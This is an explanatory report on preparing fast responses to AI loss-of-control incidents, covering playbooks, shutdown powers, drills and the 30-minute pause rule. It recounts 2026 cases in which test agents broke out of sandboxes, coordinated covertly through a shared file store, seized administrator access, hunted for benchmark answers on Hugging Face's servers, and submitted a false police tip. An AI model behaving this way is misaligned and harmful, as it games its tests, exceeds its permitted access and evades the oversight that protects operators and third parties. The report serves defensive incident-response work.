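# Advance plans, standing powers and exercises for fast response to AI incidents

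## Where does the time go in an emergency response, and what can be arranged in advance?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, nearly does so, or takes actions its operators did not authorize. The most serious kind is loss of control, in which operators cannot direct or stop the system. Much of the concern is about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by operating computers directly. In July 2026, for example, agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

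The harm from an AI incident depends partly on how long people take to notice, decide and act. Response time runs from the start of the incident to its containment. Containment means stopping the incident from spreading or doing further harm, even if its cause remains. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out that a contained system may survive, so long as it cannot operate freely. Responders who lift containment before eliminating the threat will have to contain it again.

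People can do some of this work before anything goes wrong. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, recommended that the US government write response plans with defined triggers, divide responsibility among agencies more clearly, set up a hotline whose staff could recognize an AI emergency, and hold regular drills. Whether such preparations save time depends on which part of the response is slow.

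### Six stages

Response time divides into detection, recognition, notification, decision, execution and verification. In this invented example, a software company uses an AI agent to maintain its code. At 18:00 on a Friday, the agent finds a password, rents servers from a cloud company and starts 100 copies of itself, which begin making more.

| Stage | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At 06:00 on Monday an automatic billing alarm shows unusual spending. | 60 |
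| Recognition | Engineers suspect a billing error, then a human thief. By 15:00 the logs convince them that the agent is copying itself. | 9 |
| Notification | They look for someone at the cloud company who can act, and reach the right person at 18:00. | 3 |
| Decision | Executives and lawyers argue over cutting off an account that paying customers also depend on. They order the shutdown at 18:00 on Tuesday. | 24 |
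| Execution | The cloud company stops the servers and cancels the password. | 2 |
| Verification | Both companies search for copies elsewhere and find none. | 6 |

Real responses are less orderly than the six stages. Staff may call the cloud company before they know what the incident is, and a search that turns up more copies means starting again from the first stage. Terms also vary between sources. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and security guidance for federal computer systems, uses "verify" to mean confirming that an incident has occurred (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*). In the six-stage division, that step is part of recognition.

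Ordinary faults in AI services provide some large-scale evidence on the early stages of a response. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's records of such faults, from June 2020 to February 2024, with faults in its other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI faults, compared with 13.7% of the others. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Engineers had to pass many of the AI reports on to other teams, and mitigation took about 1.7 times as long as for other faults. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, so the gap may have narrowed since. The faults were slow services, failed deployments and bad outputs rather than agents acting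 on their own, and an agent that hid its activity would presumably be harder to spot.

Recognizing a loss of control may be the difficult stage of the response. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests that loss of control would probably build up gradually, without obvious alarms. The warning scale in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* moves from isolated incidents in deployed systems at Level 2, through consistent patterns at Level 3, to widespread incidents at Level 4, where the signs include measurable harm.

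Reporting laws are poorly suited to a slow build-up of that kind. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, mostly don't require developers to report an incident until harm has occurred. They read SB 53 as requiring a report of an unauthorized transfer of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if it results in death, injury or property damage. But a developer may detect the transfer without being able to see the harm, which happens on someone else's machines. The only SB 53 trigger they found that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. International health rules are stricter and require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Companies don't fill the gap by themselves either. Somani,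 Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

Public health, unlike AI, has measurements of each stage of a response across many events. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, reviewed 41 events in five countries. The median was six days to detect an event, less than a day to notify the authorities and eight days to complete the early response. For Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (2026) reports medians of zero, zero and two days for the same stages across 1,435 events. A stage with a short median can still delay many responses. In Thailand, 27% of events missed the one-day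 target for notification, a larger share than missed the targets for detection or response.

### Four kinds of advance measure

Microsoft argues in its guidance on AI incidents that every question a company answers beforehand saves time during the response. This is true only of questions that would otherwise have delayed someone. A company that learns of its incidents three weeks late gains little from deciding in advance who signs the shutdown order.

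A playbook is a written plan that says which signs trigger which actions, who takes them and whom they tell. It can shorten recognition, because staff compare what they see with a list of signs, and notification, because the contact details are in the plan. It can also shorten decision and execution, because someone has already worked out the options and the steps. It speeds up detection only if somebody is watching for the signs it lists. If it only tells staff to ask the chief executive, they still have to wait for the chief executive to decide. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, and suggest covering the most common incidents and a few processes that staff might need urgently.

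The playbooks of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are examples of plans made in advance. CISA helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, and it can order civilian federal agencies to act on a threat by a deadline. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that AI companies and experts help update the playbooks.

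Standing authority shortens the decision stage. It is a lasting legal or organizational power, held by a named office, to order an emergency action. Pre-authorization is narrower, because it is permission given before the emergency to take one defined action without further approval. A default action happens automatically unless someone decides otherwise within a set time. Nelson and colleagues say a response policy usually specifies which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment.

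Gruetzemacher would go as far as automatic circuit-breakers, like trading halts on a stock exchange, for accidents such as AI systems interacting too fast for human oversight, but prefers deliberate steps that a responsible official authorizes one at a time against a system that actively works to undermine human control. None of these powers helps until a person or sensor has detected the problem, and people who can use a power quickly can also use it on a false alarm.

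Standing contacts are named people in governments, cloud companies and AI developers who can reach one another at short notice. They mainly speed up notification. They may also help with detection, since a cloud provider sees events across all its customers and, as Nelson and colleagues note, may spot malicious activity sooner than any one customer. The provider is often the one that has to switch off the machines, so a good contact there can also speed up execution. But a contact who lacks the power to act doesn't make the decision any faster, even if they answer at once.

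In the United States, the government contact might be CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that evaluates advanced models. CNAS wants CAISI to be the lead agency for AI risks. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the government, including for whether they can create and deploy copies of themselves. In the EU, the European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

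Exercises can speed up a response by exposing problems beforehand. In a tabletop exercise, officials or staff talk through their response to an invented emergency; in a fuller drill, they operate the actual systems. Either can turn up an outdated phone number, a power that two offices each believe the other holds, or a shutdown procedure that nobody present knows how to carry out. Practice may also help people recognize an emergency and decide what to do more quickly. An exercise that begins with "you have just discovered that" gives participants no practice at detection, so it cannot improve it. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for AI developers, and CNAS recommends regular joint exercises for government, companies and nonprofits.

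### Why hours may matter

If an agent corrupts 50 records an hour, stopping it 23 hours sooner saves 1,150 records. The arithmetic changes when the harmful thing multiplies. Suppose N0 copies exist at the start and their number doubles every d hours. If removal begins after T hours, responders meet

N0 × 2^(T/d)

copies. Starting S hours sooner turns the exponent into (T − S)/d, which divides the number of copies by 2^(S/d).

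In the invented example, 96 hours pass before anyone removes a copy, and the decision takes 24 of them. If the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, the original 100 double eight times, to 25,600. Deciding in one hour instead of 24 saves 23 hours and divides that number by 2^(23/12), or about 3.8, leaving roughly 6,800. If the number doubles every seven days, there are 149 copies when removal begins after the slow decision and 135 after the fast one, a difference of about 10%.

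So the value of a fast decision depends heavily on the doubling time, which defenders can partly influence. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model a population of AI agents that break into computers to start more agents. In each round of attempts, lasting τ hours, an agent succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ new agents on average. Over the same round, a fraction μ of the existing agents drops out because their access expires or someone shuts them down. The population grows at the rate (κq − μ)/τ, so it doubles every τ × ln 2/(κq − μ) hours if κq is larger than μ. If κq is smaller than μ, the population shrinks.

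The population's doubling time depends heavily on how many agents drop out each round. In a made-up example, a round lasts six hours, half the attempts succeed, and each success adds one agent. The population then doubles about every 12 hours if 15% of agents drop out per round, but takes about seven days to double if 47.5% do. Above 50%, it doesn't grow.

The doubling formula rests on three assumptions:

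- **Growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time.** Growth slows as vulnerable machines run out, and then the formula overstates what delay costs. It can also speed up. When agents in Crawley and Tanaka's model share discoveries, a larger group succeeds more often, and there is a critical size below which the population dwindles and above which it takes off. In one of their illustrations the critical size is about 463 agents, while a test with 16 would show only decline.
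- **Removal starts only at the end.** A company that shuts down some copies on the first day, while the lawyers are still talking, has already lengthened the doubling time.
- **Removal then outpaces growth.** If it does not, an early start only slows the spread. In the model with collaboration, responders need not catch every copy at once, because a population that they push below the critical size goes on shrinking.

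How fast real copies would multiply is unknown. In a laboratory test reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent produced a chain of three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, on machines that the researchers had made easy to break into. The test shows that an agent could copy itself within hours, but it does not give a doubling time for the open internet, where machines have defenses and owners who remove intruders. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not claim that current agent populations are near a takeoff threshold. Gruetzemacher allows that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can decide how to respond, in which case even cutting the decision time from a day to an hour would not be enough.

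### What slow detection does to a fast decision

Speeding up a stage can save no more than the length of that stage. In the invented example, a shutdown power that made the decision instant would still leave 72 hours before removal, and with a 12-hour doubling time responders would face 6,400 copies. Halving the detection time from 60 hours to 30 would help more, reducing the number to about 4,500 even with the full day of argument.

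Detection can take much longer than sixty hours. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security firm's own investigations, puts the median time that intruders spent in a network before detection at 14 days in 2025, up from 11. Mandiant's cases include spies who work hard to stay hidden, and a careless AI agent might be noticed much sooner. But where detection does take 14 days, cutting the decision from 24 hours to one shortens the two stages together by only about 6%. By the formula, the faster decision still means 3.8 times fewer copies at a 12-hour doubling time. But 14 days at that rate is 28 doublings, or growth of more than 250 million-fold, and the population would run out of machines long before then. Removal might no longer work at all by that point. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone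 detects the danger.

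## How long did the responses to the AI incidents of 2026 take?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been reaching the internet for eleven and a half days before an alarm led OpenAI to stop them. Staff began stopping the test runs less than six hours after the alarm and just over six days after the attack had ended.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards, took part. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers, and went looking for them instead of solving the tasks. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and downloaded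 four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was a set of solutions to the tests, according to passages from Hugging Face's account reposted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Most of the times below come from a table in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, which lists events in UTC, many of them to the minute. The other main source is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on July 27, 2026. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but both companies have an interest in protecting their reputations.

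### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem before July 8. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a company file store as a message board, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI reports no response to either observation.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts this among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

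OpenAI detected the agents' activity on June 27, less than a day after they had gained administrator control of the file store and two weeks before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. But the staff on call didn't recognize how serious it was and judged that they didn't need to stop the run. A delegated shutdown power would probably have made no difference, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the staff lacked the authority to stop it. A playbook might have changed their judgment if it had said, for example, that a run must stop whenever its agents use an unapproved channel to move around the network.

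The third warning came late on July 4, when the agents' traffic overloaded the file store and knocked it out. Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5 and quickly rebuilt the system, which was running at 01:16 the next morning, 5 hours 26 minutes later. By then they had blocked the flaw that the agents had used and removed a shared password. But the incident response leaders did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had found eight days earlier, or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again.

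Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment too early fits this case well. The staff had repaired the software, and the agents that had broken it resumed work. A playbook could have set a condition for restarting, such as a written explanation of why the agents had behaved as they did, but meeting it would have taken a lot of work. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past model runs to explain the behavior, and a company that waited for such a review after every fault would run few evaluations. An easier rule to follow would have been to show the June 27 findings to whoever approved the restart.

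### From the breakout to the last checkpoint

The table below measures time from July 8, when the agents regained the outside access that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Measuring from the first forbidden internet access in May would add six weeks.

| Stage | What happened at OpenAI (UTC) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agents reach the internet at 00:06 on July 8. A security tool raises an alert at 12:03 on July 19. | 11 days 12 hours |
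| Recognition and decision | Staff investigate the alert and begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Notification | On July 20 OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the link between the two cases emerges. | Within 36 hours of the alert |
| Execution | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym entirely on July 20. Staff report the research model's family shut down by July 23, and the company stops the model's training and inference (running it) on July 25. | 1 to 6 days after the alert |
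| Verification | OpenAI finds another saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, and shuts it down on July 29. | 10 days after the alert |

Detection took 98% of the time between the breakout and the first attempt to stop the runs. If containment came only on July 25, when training and inference ended, the share falls to about two-thirds. The exact start is also uncertain. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins at 02:28 on July 9. The programmer Simon Willison gives July 8 in his post about that reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), but calls it a Thursday, which was July 9. Counting from Hugging Face's time, more than ten days still passed before the alert.

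Nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to shut down, so no playbook or shutdown power could have shortened those days. The alert came only because agents had started attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI has since expanded a system that checks agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior. The company estimates that the current version would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The page would have come about nine days before the actual alert, early enough to prevent the breach.

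OpenAI made this estimate after learning what the agents had done, and it gives no figure for how often the same system would have paged staff about harmless activity in those weeks. A page also helps only if staff act on it. Staff received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, which is presumably why OpenAI now expects them to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

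The alert went off at 5:03 on Sunday morning, July 19, in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Two hours and 40 minutes later, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 16:48 the agents created an administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, and staff deleted the account eight hours after it was created.

This incident is the best case for advance permission to stop the runs. If the first person on call had frozen ExploitGym within two hours, the agents would not have reached the secrets. But the alert only flagged unusual activity by certain internal accounts, and OpenAI connected it to ExploitGym later. Someone with permission to stop ExploitGym would first have had to identify it as the cause. OpenAI does not say how much of the five and a half hours was spent identifying the cause and how much was spent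 deciding what to do, so permission alone could have saved anything from minutes to most of the afternoon. Permission to freeze the whole research environment on any unexplained alert of this kind would have avoided the problem, but it would also have interrupted a lot of unrelated research whenever the alert was false.

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 of the storage areas used for messages. Shutting down the model itself took longer. Staff reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, but OpenAI says it stopped the research model's training and inference on July 25, and the last checkpoint was found on July 29. OpenAI does not explain the gap between July 23 and July 25. The later step also covered models derived from the research model, which may account for some of the gap.

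A current list of every place a model runs, and a tested way to stop it in all of them, could have shortened this part of the response by days. OpenAI says it is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The delay did no known harm, since OpenAI's table of events lists no agent activity after July 19. Taking ten days to find the last running checkpoint would matter much more if the model were hiding copies of itself.

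### How quickly Hugging Face responded

A Hugging Face server first leaked internal data at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, and the agents ran their first command there at 16:07. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut off network access, according to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). So no more than about 58 hours passed between the first leak and containment, roughly a fifth of the time OpenAI took to get an alert.

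Hugging Face could have responded sooner. Its security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was going on, but accounts differ on what went wrong next. noze says that nobody connected the signals in time because the alert's severity was not raised as it should have been. techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that the tools did connect the signals but failed to alert the staff on call.

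Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on July 16, says that a serious alert now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This preparation takes little effort and could have saved much of a weekend, but it doesn't help when the software rates an attack as minor.

The accounts also disagree about when Hugging Face's staff found out. The company wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday. Both could be true if the software flagged the attack on Saturday and people understood it on Monday, though neither source says so. techtrenches.dev puts containment on July 16, three days after the last recorded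 action, but may have confused it with the disclosure date. Going by the other two accounts, Hugging Face took between a few hours and two days to stop the attack after detecting it.

### Safeguards that locked out the defenders

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had touched. The log held more than 17,000 events, too many to read by hand, so the team tried to use AI models from commercial providers. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

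The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials that appeared in the log inside the company.

The analysis mattered for containment as well as for the later report, because a company cannot cancel all the stolen passwords without knowing which ones were taken. The agents had encoded much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze.

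Hugging Face does not say how long the refusals delayed it. It advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run on one's own infrastructure before an incident. noze adds that the response plan should name this fallback model and that someone should test it in advance. A fallback would also help when a hosted model is unavailable for unrelated reasons. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June because of US export controls.

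This approach requires hardware that can run a large model, which a small company may not have. Alternatively, AI providers could approve known security teams in advance so that safeguards don't block their requests. Hugging Face told the providers about its experience and said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Loosening those safeguards for anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would also help attackers.

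### Two investigations of one attack

For a week after the attack ended, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose agents they were. On July 16 it publicly disclosed an attack by autonomous agents running on an unknown model.

As a Hugging Face customer, OpenAI contacted the company the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) dates this inquiry to July 16 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In its later report, OpenAI dates the inquiry to July 17.

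The connection emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's staff were investigating the previous day's alert and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

A standing contact alone might not have helped much, because the two companies had no trouble reaching each other. They were already in touch on July 17, but OpenAI asked the wrong question. If Hugging Face had found the server name by then, a routine exchange of technical evidence could have revealed the link three days earlier. OpenAI might then have stopped the runs before the agents broke further into its own systems on July 19. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found the name, and if it was after July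 17, the exchange would have achieved little.

OpenAI could also have checked its own agents without outside help. On July 16 it could read that unidentified AI agents had attacked a major AI platform, and eleven days earlier it had found evidence that someone or something had taken over its file store during agent evaluations. A playbook could require every developer to search its recent test runs whenever another company reports an attack by unknown AI agents. Such a search might have caught the problem up to three days before the July 19 alert. It could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended on July 13.

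### Anthropic and the false police tip

Sabin notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

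Anthropic's incident took far longer to come to light than OpenAI's. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police marked the tip as spam. Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that it took two months to detect the incident and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

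Anthropic's two months is about five times as long as OpenAI's eleven and a half days. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Anthropic's includes notification, and the public accounts don't show how long each stage took. The difference is still easy to believe. OpenAI's agents eventually set off a security alarm by attacking the company's internal systems, whereas a model that fills in a public web form produces ordinary traffic, which a security tool looking for intruders would have little reason to flag.

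A faster shutdown would not have prevented the tip either, because the tip was sent as soon as the model submitted the form. Anthropic could have told the police sooner, so that no detective spent time on an invented lead. The spam label seems to have prevented that, but a more convincing tip might not have been marked as spam. A list of the outside organizations that a model could reach during a test, with a contact for each, would speed up notification once someone noticed a problem, but someone would still have to review what the models do online to notice it.

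Anthropic eventually suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so staff don't have to find each unsafe test before they can stop it. But Anthropic can no longer use those evaluations to test how its models behave on the real internet.

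## What does a playbook for an AI incident contain?

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly worked out what the agents on the research network were doing. They then had to judge for themselves whether it was serious enough to stop. With a playbook, a company decides before an incident which signs are serious, who may act on them, what happens if nobody decides, which evidence to save, whom to tell and when work may resume.

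OpenAI said in its August 2026 report that it is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Misaligned behavior is behavior that departs from what a model's developers intended.

### From the trigger to the restart

A trigger is a sign that staff must act on. OpenAI's list will include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security controls. None of these requires proof of harm, whereas most triggers in the reporting laws do.

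Two of the three behaviors had appeared by the middle of May. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the online files it needed, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the company file store. Within a week, other agents were leaving one another notes in the same store. The agents used passwords that OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw, so a tool that looks for break-ins would have detected little. Each trigger in a playbook therefore needs a monitor that can recognize it, and triggers based on a past incident may not fit a new one.

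Severity levels in a playbook determine which alerts wake someone up. Companies may have a lot of alerts to sort. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped test environments over the summer. At OpenAI, the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. For training runs, the company is setting thresholds that separate behavior needing immediate containment from behavior that staff can correct during the run or before the next one. A wrong rating can prevent the rest of the plan from working, as may have happened at Hugging Face.

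A playbook also names the people who make decisions during an incident. OpenAI intends to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart, and which teams must take part. On July 5, the response leaders repaired the file store without knowing about the agents' message board. Someone who studies model behavior might have asked why the agents were writing to each other.

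Responders in a hurry tend to delete evidence, so the plan should list what to save first. OpenAI copied the files that its agents had stored in an outside account before removing them. If staff had wiped the account first, they would have lost the credentials that connected the two investigations. In an AI incident, the evidence also includes the agents' written reasoning, their instructions and the exact version of the model.

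Good records can also keep a shutdown small, because an organization that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, argues that ordinary incident frameworks, including NIST's, are inadequate for systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe.

The notification list covers affected companies, the makers of any vulnerable software, the authorities (some laws set deadlines) and the public. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the file-store software, about the first flaw on July 6, a day after opening its investigation. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws to one another, but they have no comparable routine for telling an outside party that their AI agent may have broken into its servers.

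The conditions for restarting are easy to neglect because the emergency feels over by then. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in the file store, and used them to make themselves administrators again. A restart rule could require searching for anything the agents left behind as well as repairing the flaw they used. After the attack, OpenAI began approving restarts separately for each kind of work, with limits on the network, the instructions and the environment. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume.

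### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

The most specific part of OpenAI's plan is its default action, which is to pause. When a severe alert pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They may also end an experiment sooner.

Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone can show that it is harmless, so an engineer who pauses one has only done what the company expects. Usually, a test continues until someone makes the case for stopping it, and an engineer who halts a colleague's expensive run at five in the morning may have to justify that to the colleague later.

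The change would have mattered on June 27 if the alert had counted as severe. Staff knew the alert was real but let the run continue, which the 30-minute rule does not allow.

A simple calculation shows when such a rule makes sense. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of a needless pause. Letting the activity continue has an expected cost of pH, and pausing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Pausing is therefore the cheaper choice when

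p > C/(C + H).

Suppose a needless pause wastes $5,000 of computing and staff time, while a real incident would do $1 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alert has more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. Half an hour of reading logs will seldom bring the chance below that, so "pause unless you are sure" is close to the right rule. If a needless pause interrupts a service and costs $500,000, the threshold rises to 33%, and pausing on doubt alone becomes much harder to defend. OpenAI's rule covers its own research and testing, where pauses are relatively cheap.

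OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up something concerning, which is separate from the 30 minutes for clearing an alert. If both steps took the full time, an hour would pass before the pause. That is still far less than the five and a half hours on July 19, although staff also had to identify the cause that day.

The rule still has two weaknesses. The teams judge for themselves what counts as conclusive, so a tired responder could declare an alert false in the 29th minute. The rule also depends on somebody answering the page. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond "within a short period of time", but does not say how short. With such a system, a faulty monitor could end evaluations overnight that had nothing wrong with them, but staff can run most evaluations again, so they are a reasonable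 place to try automatic termination.

### One alert, minute by minute

In this invented example, a developer is testing an agent on a closed network at 3 a.m. on a Saturday. The developer's playbook copies the 30-minute rule and adds an automatic stop if nobody answers a page within ten minutes.

| Minute | What happens | Part of the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor detects the agent uploading a file to a public file-sharing site. | Trigger |
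| 1 | Any outside contact from a closed test counts as severe, so the system pages the on-call engineer. | Severity level |
| 7 | She answers, four minutes before the automatic stop. | Default action if nobody answers |
| 12 | She finds the run and sees that the file contains a password. It could be a fake one that the test's author planted, but the author is asleep. | Investigation |
| 31 | She still cannot tell, so she pauses this run and all others of the same test. | Default action if doubt remains |
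| 35 | A colleague copies the machines' memory, the agents' reasoning and the network logs. | Evidence |
| 50 | The password proves to be real. The security lead cancels it and asks the file-sharing company to save the file and then remove it. | Named decision-maker and notification |
| 90 | A search shows that a second agent downloaded the file in minute 20 and tried the password on another company's server. The security lead calls that company. | Verification and notification |
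| Monday | Engineers have blocked the route and removed what the agents left behind. An executive outside the testing team approves the restart. | Conditions for restarting |

Waiting for the author to wake up at eight would have given the agents another four and a half hours. The company would have lost a few hours of testing if the password had been fake.

The pause still came too late to stop the second agent. A stricter playbook would pause first and investigate afterwards, which would have stopped the agent with 19 minutes to spare. It would also interrupt work for every severe alert, including those that the engineer could have cleared in five minutes. The better version depends on how many alerts are false, which a company can learn from its own records, and how fast an agent can do damage.

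The engineer could pause every run of the test at once because someone had built the switch beforehand. She also needed a monitor that the agent had not disabled. US agencies focus on preparations like these in their advice to developers.

### The ten practices of October 2026

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI, and the NIST unit formerly called CAISI now has the phrase in its name.

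The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company. They separately define near misses as events that carried a foreseeable risk of becoming incidents. They exclude cases in which an attacker planted the instructions. Responders often won't know at the time whether an attacker was involved, so they would be wise to start the same procedure either way.

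The first two practices concern preparation, and Practice 1 covers technical controls. The agencies advise companies to give agents only the access a task requires, run them on machines that are discarded after one use, restrict communication between agents to intended channels and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway. Companies should also map the routes by which an agent could persist or communicate unnoticed, especially any that would let it copy a model's weights or run the model undetected. OpenAI's agents exploited a file store and a password that many test runs shared. Single-use machines and separate channels are meant to prevent this kind of sharing.

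Most of the work needed for a fast shutdown also belongs to this stage. The agencies ask for a control policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, systems that can enforce the policy automatically, and ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. They want companies to test these controls with people and AI systems before relying on them.

Practice 2 covers people and organization. A company should define the signs of an incident and a way to score its severity, run drills, open a channel for outsiders to report problems, and work with independent auditors. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so there is no common scale yet. Two developers could rate the same escape differently, and a government office that received both reports would have trouble comparing them.

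Practices 3 and 4 cover detection, which includes monitoring for unexpected activity and testing and protecting the monitors themselves. The monitors need protection because an agent may attack them. On July 19, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

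During the response, companies should collect and analyze evidence (practice 5) and shut down the undesired activity (practice 6). Johnson describes the aim as a "shut down policy" that governs when a model or test should go offline. He adds that the agencies want executives to be briefed on the risks and then be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project.

Requiring an executive to hear the risks first is sensible for a restart. Had OpenAI done this before its evaluations resumed on July 7, the executive might have learned about the message board. The same requirement could delay a pause by hours, because briefing an executive before dawn on a Sunday takes time that the 30-minute rule is meant to save. A company can combine the two approaches by letting on-call staff stop an activity but allowing only executives to restart it.

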